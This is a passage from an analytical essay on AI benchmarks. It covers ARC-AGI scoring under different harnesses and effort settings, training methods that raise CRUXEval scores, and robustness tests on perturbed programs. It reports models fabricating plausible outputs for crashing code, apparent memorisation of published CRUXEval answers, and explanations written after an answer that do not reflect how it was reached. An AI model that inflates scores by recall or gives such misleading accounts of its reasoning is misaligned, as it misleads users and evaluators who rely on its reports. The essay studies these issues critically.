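High effort can also make a test hard to complete. ARC Prize tested o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at high effort on ARC-AGI-1 and received answers to only 29 of 100 tasks. The model got 89% of those right, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* warns against reporting that figure because the answered tasks were not representative. The score would be about 26% under the current leaderboard rule, which counts missing answers as wrong.

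Spending limits have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 testing limit, so the organisation decided to cap the cost of each game. A cap makes sense for a test of efficiency, but it means a slow model can score zero on levels it might eventually have completed.

### Which score measures the model?

OpenAI reported the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Constantin objects that people then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. Constantin also points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

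The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly unfair, but the harness doesn't explain everything. The scores for both models under both conditions are:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 99.9% semi-private |

GPT-6 Astra has by far the highest score in both columns, so much of the improvement came from the model. The title of Constantin's article credits the harness and not the model, which is an overstatement. With the Standard harness alone, the record rose from 30.2% to 62.7% in about six weeks.

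The result at zero effort also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If that setting switches off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had little or none to retain. The gain would then have to come from something else, such as the summaries of earlier play or thoughts the model wrote in its visible replies. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, so its experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

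The case for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same simple interface, so differences between scores come from the models and not the engineering around them, and weaknesses are easier to see. The harness also tests the useful skill of deciding what to write down for later. With the Provider Adapter, outsiders cannot inspect the reasoning passed from one move to the next, and each company's service may handle it differently.

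OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. Its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products run them that way, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions that few users would choose. The human baseline supports this argument, because the human testers could remember their earlier thinking, and a model that cannot do so is at a disadvantage.

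Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he approves of general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He acknowledges that using different settings for each company may make comparisons less equal, but finds this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. Since September 2026, ARC Prize's policy has been to publish and label results from both harnesses.

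Chollet's distinction is sensible. Retained reasoning and compaction add no information about the games, so anything the model knows about a game comes from playing it or from training. The Provider Adapter score is therefore the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, and it shows how much a model's performance depends on access to its earlier reasoning.

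## How do CRUXEval scores respond to training?

The companies that make the highest-scoring models publish little about how they trained them, so outsiders cannot tell what raised the models' CRUXEval scores. Smaller open models provide better evidence because researchers can test the same model before and after a known course of training. Some of these models have gained more than 20 points. They may have become better at following programs, or only better at answering the kind of question used in CRUXEval.

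### Training on answers alone

In an early experiment, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on 138,889 examples generated with CRUXEval's recipe but without its filters. Each example contained a function and a line of code stating what it returns for one input. The examples included no intermediate steps, so the model had to learn to answer directly.

In the strictest version, the researchers removed every example whose function appeared in the benchmark. In another, which they call "cheating", half of the training mixture was benchmark functions with different inputs. That half came from only 7,259 examples, about nine per benchmark function, so the model saw each of these examples about 19 times as often as any other.

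Even with this help, accuracy levelled off below 70% on both tasks, while accuracy on the training examples kept rising. The trained model still did far better than the untrained one, which scored 46.5% on input prediction and 41.1% on output prediction, and about as well as GPT-4 without chain of thought.

The rising training accuracy shows that the model could memorize answers, so a leak of CRUXEval's exact input-output pairs could raise a score without any reasoning. But repeated training on a function with some inputs did not reliably enable the model to predict its output for a new input. Leaked functions would therefore help much less than leaked answers, and familiarity with the 800 functions alone is unlikely to explain a score of 99%.

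The plateau is weaker evidence of how far training can raise a score, because the model had to answer without writing out any steps, which limits how much computation it can do. Tang and colleagues later found a similar limit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Alibaba. It scored 61.0% on output prediction when it could reason first, but a version they trained to answer directly scored 53.8%.

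Gu and colleagues also found that some of the model's improvement came from learning the format of the answers. The training examples had the form `f(input) == output` for output prediction and `output == f(input)` for input prediction, so the missing part always came last. The two forms mean the same thing in Python, but accuracy on input prediction was almost 10 points lower when the model was trained on one form and tested on the other. Gu and colleagues compare this with the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Training on the mismatched form still gave higher accuracy than no training.

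### Training on written reasoning

Gu and colleagues suggested two better kinds of training material, correct chains of thought and code that shows the program's state after each step. Other researchers have since tried both.

SemCoder and CodeI/O use chains of thought. According to Tang and colleagues, a stronger "teacher" model writes out its reasoning as it predicts inputs and outputs, and a program runs the code to check its answers. The developers then fine-tune a smaller model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. SemCoder used about 23,000 examples and CodeI/O about 3.5 million.

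The gains were small when Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct in *ExecVerify*, a later paper from largely the same team. The output prediction score rose from 61.0% to 66.7% with SemCoder and to 62.5% with CodeI/O. The input prediction score fell by 0.7 points with SemCoder and rose by 1.9 with CodeI/O. The average score on tests of writing code changed little, from 51.0% to 52.1% with SemCoder and 49.0% with CodeI/O. The team was promoting a rival method, so it had little reason to get the best out of older ones, but Qin and colleagues also found only small gains in their own comparison.

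One likely reason is that many of the training problems were too easy or too hard. Tang and colleagues sampled 15,000 problems from each method. The untrained 7B model solved about 70% of the SemCoder problems on its first attempt, while stronger models failed on 52.1% of the CodeI/O problems. SemCoder's programs also tended to imitate the structure of real software. One defines a class with seven methods for storing variable names, but following it requires little more than renaming an entry in a dictionary.

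### Training on execution traces

Meta's Code World Model uses program states instead. *CWM* (2025), from the company's FAIR CodeGen team, describes it as an open model with 32 billion parameters. During mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the team trained the model on many records of Python programs running and of software agents at work. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and software engineering.

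According to *Debugging code world models*, each step of a Python trace pairs an action, meaning the line that runs, with the resulting state, meaning the value of every variable. Two dots mark a variable that has not changed. In a simplified version of this format, the `rstrip` function from CRUXEval gives the following trace:

```text
Action: def f(s)             State: {"s": "xxxxaaee"}
Action: s = s.rstrip("a")    State: {"s": ..}
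Action: s = s.rstrip("e")    State: {"s": "xxxxaa"}
Action: return s             State: {"s": ..}
```

During training, the model learns to predict each action and state from the program and the steps so far. The second line of the trace shows that the first `rstrip` changes nothing, a fact GPT-4 missed. The Python interpreter produces the trace, so every step is correct and the developers do not need a teacher model to explain the program.

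*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment in which the CWM team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without Python traces. Adding the traces raised its output prediction score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in existing software and its fixes are checked by running tests, the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference equivalent to one of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

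The experiment shows that a model can gain 29 points on CRUXEval without getting measurably better at fixing bugs. The traces may still have taught it something useful for software work. The model was tested on CRUXEval just after mid-training, but on SWE-bench only after further fine-tuning, which may have weakened any benefit of the traces. Fixing a bug also requires finding the relevant code in a large project, and an agent can run that code instead of predicting what it does.

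The training material also closely resembled the test. A trace of a Python function ends with the function's return value, which is what a model must predict in CRUXEval's output prediction task.

### Rewarding correct answers

CodeReasoner, the training method that Tang and colleagues proposed, adds reinforcement learning after a round of fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning.

Their training problems resemble CRUXEval's. For each method of Python's built-in types, the open model QwQ-32B wrote short functions that used it, sometimes with required loops or conditions. The researchers then made variants with random strings as inputs and discarded programs that failed or returned more than 50 characters. CRUXEval's functions also came from prompts naming built-in methods, and many of its inputs are random-looking strings. However, the researchers removed any program that shared ten consecutive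 tokens with a test problem.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote five answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 2, while a wrong or overlong one earned 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer by subtracting the average reward of the five from its own reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If two of the five answers are right, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.98. Each right answer then scores (2 − 0.8)/0.98, or about +1.2, and each wrong one about −0.8. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all five answers are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the difficulty of the problems matters here too.

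The table shows what each stage contributed on CRUXEval.

| Training of the 7B model | Output prediction | Input prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 75.1% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Both | 85.6% | 86.3% |

Fine-tuning taught the model some facts about Python. For example, one function adds the items of an argument to a list. Given the string "naSmmo", the untrained model added the whole string as a single item, while the fine-tuned model correctly added its six letters one by one. But the fine-tuned model often failed to stop reasoning. When asked for an input to the same function, it kept switching between a string and a list.

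Reinforcement learning cut the share of the model's answers that ran past the length limit from about 35% to about 5%. Some of the final improvement therefore came from the model learning to finish its answers, which is useful but different from following programs more accurately.

The training also improved output prediction on a different kind of program, the contest solutions in LiveCodeBench, where the score rose from 58.0% to 81.0%. It helped less with other questions about running code. On REval, the trained model was barely better at predicting which line runs next, scoring 51.4%, up from 49.7%. Meta's Llama3-8B, trained in the same way, improved from 39.3% to 71.0% on CRUXEval output prediction, but its accuracy on the values and types of variables in REval fell from 38.8% to 12.9%. The researchers did not test whether CodeReasoner improved code writing or mathematics.

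### Rewarding correct steps

A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still get the right answer, and a reward based only on the answer then reinforces the mistake. Two later methods therefore also check the intermediate steps.

ExecVerify, the method of Tang and colleagues, asks the model questions such as what value a variable has after a certain line, or which line runs next. The interpreter supplies the correct answers. The reward for output prediction is:

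```text
reward = 2 × (0.5 × A + 0.5 × W)

A = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0
W = the share of questions about intermediate steps answered correctly
```

Qin and colleagues object that this gives credit for later steps even after the model has gone wrong. Their method, CodeThinker, rewards consistency. The model divides the program into blocks and writes down the value of every variable after each block. Blocks with more branches and loops have more weight, and nothing after the first mistake earns any reward:

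```text
reward = P + F

P = 2 × (weight of blocks before the first mistake) / (weight of all blocks)
F = 2 if every block and the final answer are right, otherwise 0
```

Suppose a model has to predict what the `rstrip` function returns for "xxeaa". The first line removes the "a"s and leaves "xxe", and the second removes the "e" and leaves "xx". The table shows the rewards for three possible attempts if each line counts as one block and ExecVerify's questions are only about the value of `s` after each line.

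| Value after line 1 | Value after line 2 | Final answer | CodeReasoner | ExecVerify | CodeThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "xxe" | "xx" | "xx" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "xx" (wrong) | "xx" | "xx" | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "xxe" | "xxe" (wrong) | "xxe" (wrong) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second attempt reaches the right answer after a wrong first step. CodeReasoner gives it full marks, but CodeThinker scores it below the third attempt, which ends with the wrong answer.

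Judging by CRUXEval alone, rewarding the steps made little difference. Tang and colleagues compared versions of the same 7B model, all with the same fine-tuning beforehand, that differed in what the reward covered:

| What the reward covered | Output prediction (CRUXEval) | Variable values and types (REval) | Next line (REval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 83.5% | 67.2% | 51.4% |
| Final answer and variables | 84.9% | 75.7% | 54.6% |
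| Final answer and next line | 84.1% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| All of these | 85.6% | 74.5% | 73.0% |

The four versions score within about two points of each other on CRUXEval, but those rewarded for predicting the next line score about 20 points higher than the others on that task. A CRUXEval score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can follow a program's path from line to line. The table also shows that practice on either variables or the next line barely helped with the other, although both skills involve following the same program.

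ExecVerify's training functions, like CodeReasoner's, came from prompts about Python's built-in methods, and nearly half of the training problems involved strings. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved at most three times in ten before training. The trained model also improved on CRUXEval-X's versions of CRUXEval problems in six other programming languages. On 241 problems whose programs call external libraries, it gained 8.7 points, from 56.0% to 64.7%, compared with 24.6 points on CRUXEval.

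To see whether the training helped with writing code, the researchers gave the model a second round of reinforcement learning, in which it wrote programs and earned rewards for passing tests. It then averaged 57.1% on several code-writing benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for a model that had only the second round and 51.0% for a model that had neither. Practice at following programs seems to have added about three points, though the model that did both rounds also had more training overall, which could account for part of the difference.

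CodeThinker's training data was less like CRUXEval. Qin and colleagues used 651 functions from solutions to problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, with 9,142 inputs and outputs. They argue that functions built around single Python methods have too little logic to be good training material. Their training raised the same 7B model's output prediction score from 68.7% to 76.9% on CRUXEval and from 67.9% to 86.3% on LiveCodeBench.

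The same model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 43.3% to 48.6% without any training in mathematics. Most of the gain came from two of the tests, and on one of those, the AIME 2024 competition, the gain was three of the 30 problems. The model's reasoning on programs had also grown from an average of 693 tokens to 1,118, and a habit of reasoning for longer could help with mathematics regardless of what the model had learned about code. Its average score for writing code rose by only 0.13 points.

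The model's steps were still unreliable after training that rewarded consistent steps. An average of 55% of the blocks in its traces were correct, up from 15% before training, while it gave the right final answer on 83% of the problems. So on at least 27% of the problems, it reached the right answer with at least one mistake in its recorded steps. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, such as leaving out a variable that the program no longer uses.

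### Problems that a model sets itself

The reinforcement learning methods above all rely on problems that someone else prepared. In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025), the model invents its own. It proposes small Python programs and inputs, then uses them to practise predicting outputs, predicting inputs and inferring rules. The interpreter checks both the problems and the answers.

*MORE* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. The system measures how hard a proposed problem is by having the model attempt it eight times. The reward for proposing the problem is the share of attempts that fail, so a problem solved twice earns 0.75. A problem earns nothing if the model always solves it or if the model never solves it, in which case it may be impossible. Further rewards encourage the model to choose a suitable way of answering, from a direct answer to a long chain of thought, and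 to use no more text than the problem needs.

Two of the three kinds of practice problem are CRUXEval's own tasks, so Shi and colleagues treat CRUXEval as "in-distribution", meaning that it tests what the model practised. They report that models of three sizes improved on a combination of CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench's output prediction task during training, and that MORE overtook Absolute Zero. These gains are weak evidence about whether the models learned a general skill.

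The results on other tests are more informative. The table gives average scores for models that started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had no instruction training.

| Model | Writing code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.6% | 23.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% |
| MORE | 62.8% | 42.8% |

Absolute Zero raised its model's mathematics score by 15 points, although the model had practised only on Python problems that it made up. The same method raised the mathematics average of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, from 27.5% to 38.4%. When another team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 questions in mathematics and science, the model reached 41.6%. Practice on invented programs thus produced most of the gain that training on the mathematics and science questions did.

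This is the best evidence in any of these studies that practice on CRUXEval-like problems can improve reasoning more widely. But the starting models had not yet been trained to answer questions, so some of the gain could come from learning to work through a problem and state a final answer. Longer reasoning cannot fully explain MORE's gain, because its answers to mathematics problems were shorter than the untrained model's. MORE also began with fine-tuning on about 10,800 algebra questions, although this stage alone lowered the mathematics average.

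### A general skill or the test's format?

CodeReasoner and ExecVerify both scored 85.6% on CRUXEval in their developers' own tests. When Qin and colleagues tried the two methods on the same 7B model, CRUXEval scores were 12 to 14 points lower, while LiveCodeBench scores were about the same or higher.

| Method | Tested by | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner | Its developers | 85.6% | 81.0% |
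| CodeReasoner | Qin and colleagues | 73.5% | 84.6% |
| ExecVerify | Its developers | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| ExecVerify | Qin and colleagues | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| CodeThinker | Qin and colleagues | 76.9% | 86.3% |

The training data is a plausible reason. Qin and colleagues used the same training configuration for every method unless they stated otherwise. If that configuration included the LeetCode problems, the models in their comparison were trained on contest programs, which are closer to LiveCodeBench's programs than to CRUXEval's. The original models were trained on functions built around Python's own methods, as CRUXEval's are. The prompts and other settings may also have differed, so the comparison does not prove that the data was responsible.

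Part of what raises a CRUXEval score may be knowledge of what particular Python methods do, which a model can pick up from practice on similar functions. Tracing a program requires this knowledge, but having it is different from reasoning, and contest problems teach little of it.

The main evidence that training improves a general skill comes from tests on new programs. Models that practised on functions about built-in methods gained about as much on contest solutions as on CRUXEval. ExecVerify's developers found no close copies of the test problems in their training data, and the developers of CodeReasoner and CodeThinker removed programs that were too similar to the test problems. These checks cannot rule out task contamination, but recalled answers and familiarity with CRUXEval's style do not easily explain the gains on contest solutions.

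The models gained less on tests that were less like their training tasks. They improved most at predicting what a program returns, much less at related questions they had not practised, and little or not at all at writing or repairing code. Mathematics may be an exception, but the evidence is mixed. This training probably teaches a real skill at tracing short programs, along with some knowledge of Python and some habits that suit the test.

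Training a model in this skill is also inexpensive. CodeReasoner used about 36,000 generated problems to raise a 7B model's score from 61.0% to within five points of GPT-4o's 90.5% in the same study. A developer could give a much larger model this practice at little cost, either deliberately or as part of general training in code. A very high CRUXEval score is therefore good evidence that a model can trace short programs, but weak evidence that it learned to do so without extensive practice on similar problems.

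## Do CRUXEval scores hold up when the programs and inputs are changed?

Changing the inputs or variable names in CRUXEval should lower a model's score if it recalls published answers, but not if it traces the programs. Spiess and colleagues tested this on 14 models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had tied on the original benchmark but got very different scores after the changes.

### New inputs and rewritten code

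The researchers altered each original input without changing its type, then ran the function on the new input and recorded the output. Each of the 684 functions in the test ran without an error on ten new inputs.

In a separate test, they kept the inputs and rewrote the code without changing its output. One version swapped operands or blocks of code, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, and inserted code with no effect. Another replaced every variable name with a common one from 50 popular Python projects, so the new names looked normal but were unrelated to the function.

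| Model | Original | New inputs | All ten new inputs right | Restructured code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% |

The new inputs were not much harder than the old ones. Eleven smaller open models lost an average of 1.1 points on them, and GPT-5 Nano lost almost nothing.

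The fourth column shows the share of programs for which the model predicted every new output correctly. This is a stricter measure, and Spiess and colleagues argue that a model that understands a program should get it right on any input. If GPT-5.2's errors were spread randomly across programs, it would have got all ten outputs right for only about 10% of them (0.796¹⁰). It did so for 56%, so its errors are concentrated in certain programs. Where it made at least one mistake, it got nearly half of the new outputs wrong.

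GPT-5.2 can therefore follow more than half of these functions reliably, since it cannot have memorised outputs that the researchers had just generated. Its errors seem to be concentrated in particular functions rather than spread occasionally across all of them.

### Why did GPT-5.2's score fall?

Spiess and colleagues also tried a different prompt, with instructions to analyse the type and value of every variable and to name any error the code raised. One of the prompt's two worked examples raised an error. The table gives GPT-5.2's scores under every condition, on code that runs normally.

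| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.2's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| Inputs | 79.6% |
| Structure of the code | 76.4% |
| Names of the variables | 75.8% |
| Prompt | 76.2% |
| Prompt and inputs | 76.0% |

Every change lowered the score to between 75% and 80%, even one that left the function and input untouched. The other two models scored about the same with either prompt.

Memorised answers could explain why scores were so much higher on the original version than on the others. CRUXEval's answers have been public since January 2024, and OpenAI's specifications page for GPT-5.2 lists a knowledge cutoff of August 2025. Renaming variables also lowered GPT-5.2's score by 23 points, compared with an average of 2.8 points for the other 13 models in the study. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 17 models, found that renaming lowered CRUXEval scores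 by an average of 2.4 points.

The prompt result is harder to explain by memorisation. If GPT-5.2 had stored the output for each function and input, new instructions should not have stopped it from reproducing a quarter of them. The model may have seen the benchmark's whole prompt many times and reproduced the stored answers only when given that prompt. An unnoticed difference between the runs could also have caused the result.

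The model's settings better explain the lower scores. The commercial models ran on their default settings, which differ. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the default reasoning effort as "none" and advises users to encourage the model to outline its steps, but CRUXEval's prompt forbids any extra output. Gemini 3 models reason at a high level by default, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.1, including GPT-5 Nano, default to medium effort, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. The study therefore compared one model that answered more or less immediately with two that worked through the problem first.

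Reasoning effort can change scores greatly. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the later model GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 74.8% of questions about longer programs at high effort and 24.5% at its minimal setting. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2 because it is a compressed model, and compression may guard against overfitting. The models' default effort settings are a simpler explanation.

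The scoring rules probably had little to do with the differences between versions of the test. Spiess and colleagues counted a reply with several answers as right if any of them was right, but they did so in every version.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 can answer 75% to 80% of these problems without reasoning, and that something specific to the published version, probably the model's familiarity with it, raised its score to 99%. Running the model at high effort on the new inputs would show how much of the drop comes from the effort setting. The result is weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 can do when it reasons.

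Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% on outputs it could not have seen, which is the best evidence that a score of 99% can reflect real skill. Gu and colleagues' training experiment suggests that familiarity with the functions alone would not have been enough to reach that score.

### False comments

Lam and colleagues inserted comments that contradicted the code, and models answering without chain of thought lost an average of 12.0 points on CRUXEval. False messages in print statements lowered scores by about the same amount. Renaming variables, rewriting conditions and inserting useless code all at once lowered them by 13.2 points.

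False comments mislead some models much more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 25.1. Both models date from 2024, but the result fits GPT-4's mistake with the argument called `prefix`, in that models often follow what the words in a program suggest instead of what the code does. Reasoning models resisted most of the changes better, but they wrote two to three times as much to resolve the contradictions. One of them, QwQ-32B, produced more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens on a problem with a plausible false hint.

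### Inputs that raise errors

CRUXEval's filters exclude functions that fail, so the original benchmark never tests whether a model can predict that a program will crash. Some of the new inputs made functions crash, and Spiess and colleagues collected about 830 of these cases. They counted an answer as correct if it identified the error.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that mentions errors |
|---|---|---|
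| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% |

The original prompt asks for a value and does not mention errors, so a model that predicted the crash had to deviate from the prompt to report it. Many evidently made up a plausible output instead. Once the prompt allowed errors as an answer, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about as well as they did on new inputs that ran normally. The low scores in the first column therefore result mostly from models following the prompt's instructions. They still matter in practice, because a programmer who asks what a function returns may not know that it crashes.

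With the combined prompt, which covered both errors and types, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

### Rewriting loops and conditions

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) report much larger drops. They tested nine models on programs rewritten in five ways. "Mirroring", for example, changes `n % 2 == 0` to `0 == n % 2`. "Unrolling" stops a loop one or two items early and handles the rest with copies of its body after the loop. The table shows the share of CRUXEval programs that each of three models got right.

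| Version of the code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.6% | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| Variables renamed | 64.9% | 87.0% | 66.2% |
| If and else branches swapped | 33.5% | 52.9% | 41.2% |
| Comparisons mirrored | 36.1% | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| `for` loops turned into `while` loops | 29.0% | 42.2% | 29.1% |
| Loops unrolled | 16.1% | 23.0% | 24.4% |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the models lack a stable understanding of what code does. But the drops they report are probably much too large because of how they counted. A program without a loop can't have one unrolled, and if such programs stayed in the total, every model would appear to fail them.

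The results fit this explanation well. After unrolling, all nine models kept between a quarter and a third of their original score, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 (26.5% to 6.6%) to GPT-5.2. If unrolling were making the programs harder for the models, the stronger ones should have kept more of their scores. Renaming, which applies to practically every program, did little harm to any model except Gemini 3. It is also hard to believe that writing a comparison the other way round would almost halve GPT-5.2's score, when Spiess and colleagues' restructuring lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by only 3.5 points.

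The scores on the original code are odd too. Gemini 3 scored 76.8% with up to five attempts and a message after each wrong answer, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1% on a single attempt in the other study. The prompt limited the explanation to 1,000 tokens, and each problem had a five-minute limit. Either limit may have lowered Gemini 3's score. GPT-5.2's 86.0% is another score well below 99% with a prompt other than CRUXEval's own.

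A model can process equivalent programs differently. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B pairs of short programs that did the same calculation, one with a loop and one with the steps written out. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the model's internal state at about the same depth for both. The processing differed later, when the model had to turn that information into a form its remaining layers could use.

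### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also examined whether correct predictions rested on correct reasoning, but only for LiveCodeBench's 479 contest programs, because CRUXEval was too large to check by hand. Programmers labelled each explanation three times without knowing which model had written it. An explanation counted as sound only if it correctly described how the program gets from the input to the output.

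Llama 3.2 used flawed reasoning in 55% of its correct predictions, Mistral in 50%, CodeGemma in 45%, GraniteCode in 43%, SemCoder in 16%, Qwen2.5-Coder in 10% and Qwen3-Coder in 3%. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 the figure was 0.2%, or about one program each. Both models came out after LiveCodeBench, so they may have been trained on its programs, but training on a program would not by itself make a model's explanation of it correct.

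The labels seem generous. The paper's own examples of sound reasoning include two that contain false statements:

- Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. It first answered 8. After a message that this was wrong, it listed the numbers as 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and gave the total as 7. The answer is right, but the list has only six numbers.
- GraniteCode had to decide whether "a" is an acronym of "an" and "apple". It first answered "True". After the same message, it answered "False" and explained that the first letters of the two words are "an". They are "aa".

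The second example also shows a problem with allowing several attempts. When a function can return only "True" or "False", telling the model its answer is wrong reveals the right one. About 14% of GraniteCode's correct predictions and 19% of Llama 3.2's took more than one attempt and had reasoning labelled as sound, so some of these may have been guesses.

An explanation may also have had nothing to do with the answer, since a model that writes its answer first cannot use the explanation to work it out. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to find the largest product of any group of numbers from −4, −5 and −4. It answered 80 and only then went through the products, the largest of which is 20.

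For the small models, these results support the objection that marking only final answers gives credit for faulty reasoning. They match Qin and colleagues' finding that a trained 7B model often made mistakes in its recorded steps and still got the right output. For the strongest models, the problem appears rare on programs of this length.

### Where tracing itself breaks down

Some errors are unrelated to changed wording or stored answers. For example, strings are heavily over-represented among the CRUXEval outputs that Meta's CWM gets wrong. *Debugging code world models* nested simple functions inside one another to test whether the strings themselves were the cause.

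With numbers, lists, dictionaries and other types besides general strings, CWM got every problem right at a depth of five functions, although there were only ten problems per type. With strings, it got 75% right at a depth of two, 58% at three, 39% at four and 25% at five. The researchers used only string functions that CWM could almost always carry out individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If each step had succeeded independently at that rate, CWM would have got about 79% of the five-step problems right.

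The proposed explanation is the way models split text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but in "a-.-.b" the same two characters belong to different tokens, so a model asked to split the text at "-." cannot simply look for the separator's token. Each string operation can also change how the result divides into tokens, which would make the next step harder. The evidence fits this explanation, but nobody tested the same model with a different way of splitting text into tokens.

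CWM is also less accurate on long runs. In another test, it had to track five variables while a program repeatedly reassigned them, for up to 128 steps. Its accuracy fell sharply after 64 steps, mostly because it misidentified the next line the program would run. When the researchers supplied the correct line each time, it still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

Spiess and colleagues measured the length of a run by its number of decisions, counting every pass through a loop and every condition the program checks. A loop over two items that tests `x > 5 and y < 3` each time involves six decisions. Their 14 models averaged 58.5% accuracy on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. The decline was uneven, and the number of decisions was only weakly linked to whether an individual prediction was correct. Most of the models were small. Gemini 3 Pro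 did no worse on runs with more decisions, so the decline may be a limit of weaker models and not of language models in general.

### Longer programs

The best models do have trouble with longer runs of real programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) built 400 cases from 371 programs in Python and C++, mostly contest solutions. One of them takes a string of 0s and 1s. It combines the digits of every substring from left to right with the operation NAND, which gives 0 only when both values are 1, and counts how many substrings end up as 1. The program does this in a single pass, by keeping count of the substrings that end at the current digit. For the input 00110, the run looks like this:

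| Digit | Substrings ending here with value 0 | Substrings ending here with value 1 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The model has to predict the output, 9. It then gets the same program with an input of 1,002 digits, for which the output is 251,502. Two further questions ask for the values of certain variables partway through the run on the longer input and just after the loop ends. The models had no tools, and the table shows their scores at high reasoning effort.

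| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

On the Python programs, switching to the longer input changed 339 of these models' answers from right to wrong and only 26 from wrong to right. Four models that scored within 11 points of one another on the shorter runs differed by up to 49 points on the variables.

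The length of the run may not be the only cause. A longer input can also make the program take different branches, involve larger numbers and require a longer answer. The questions about variables add a new answer format and a stopping point that the model has to find. When the researchers compared runs of different lengths within the same kind of question, they found no clear sign that having more information to track in total made errors more likely. A model also may not need to simulate every step. The 1,002-digit input repeats "01", so a solver could find the pattern in the counts and calculate the total directly.

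The hardest cases came from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. The researchers ran one of its routines on 30 different inputs, which gave 120 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered six correctly, and the other models answered none correctly.

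## How do ARC-AGI scores respond to training?

Training on similar problems can raise a model's CRUXEval score by more than 20 points. The same kind of effect would be a more serious problem for ARC-AGI, because Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for. The best evidence of how training affects ARC-AGI scores comes from the annual competition, whose winners publish their methods.

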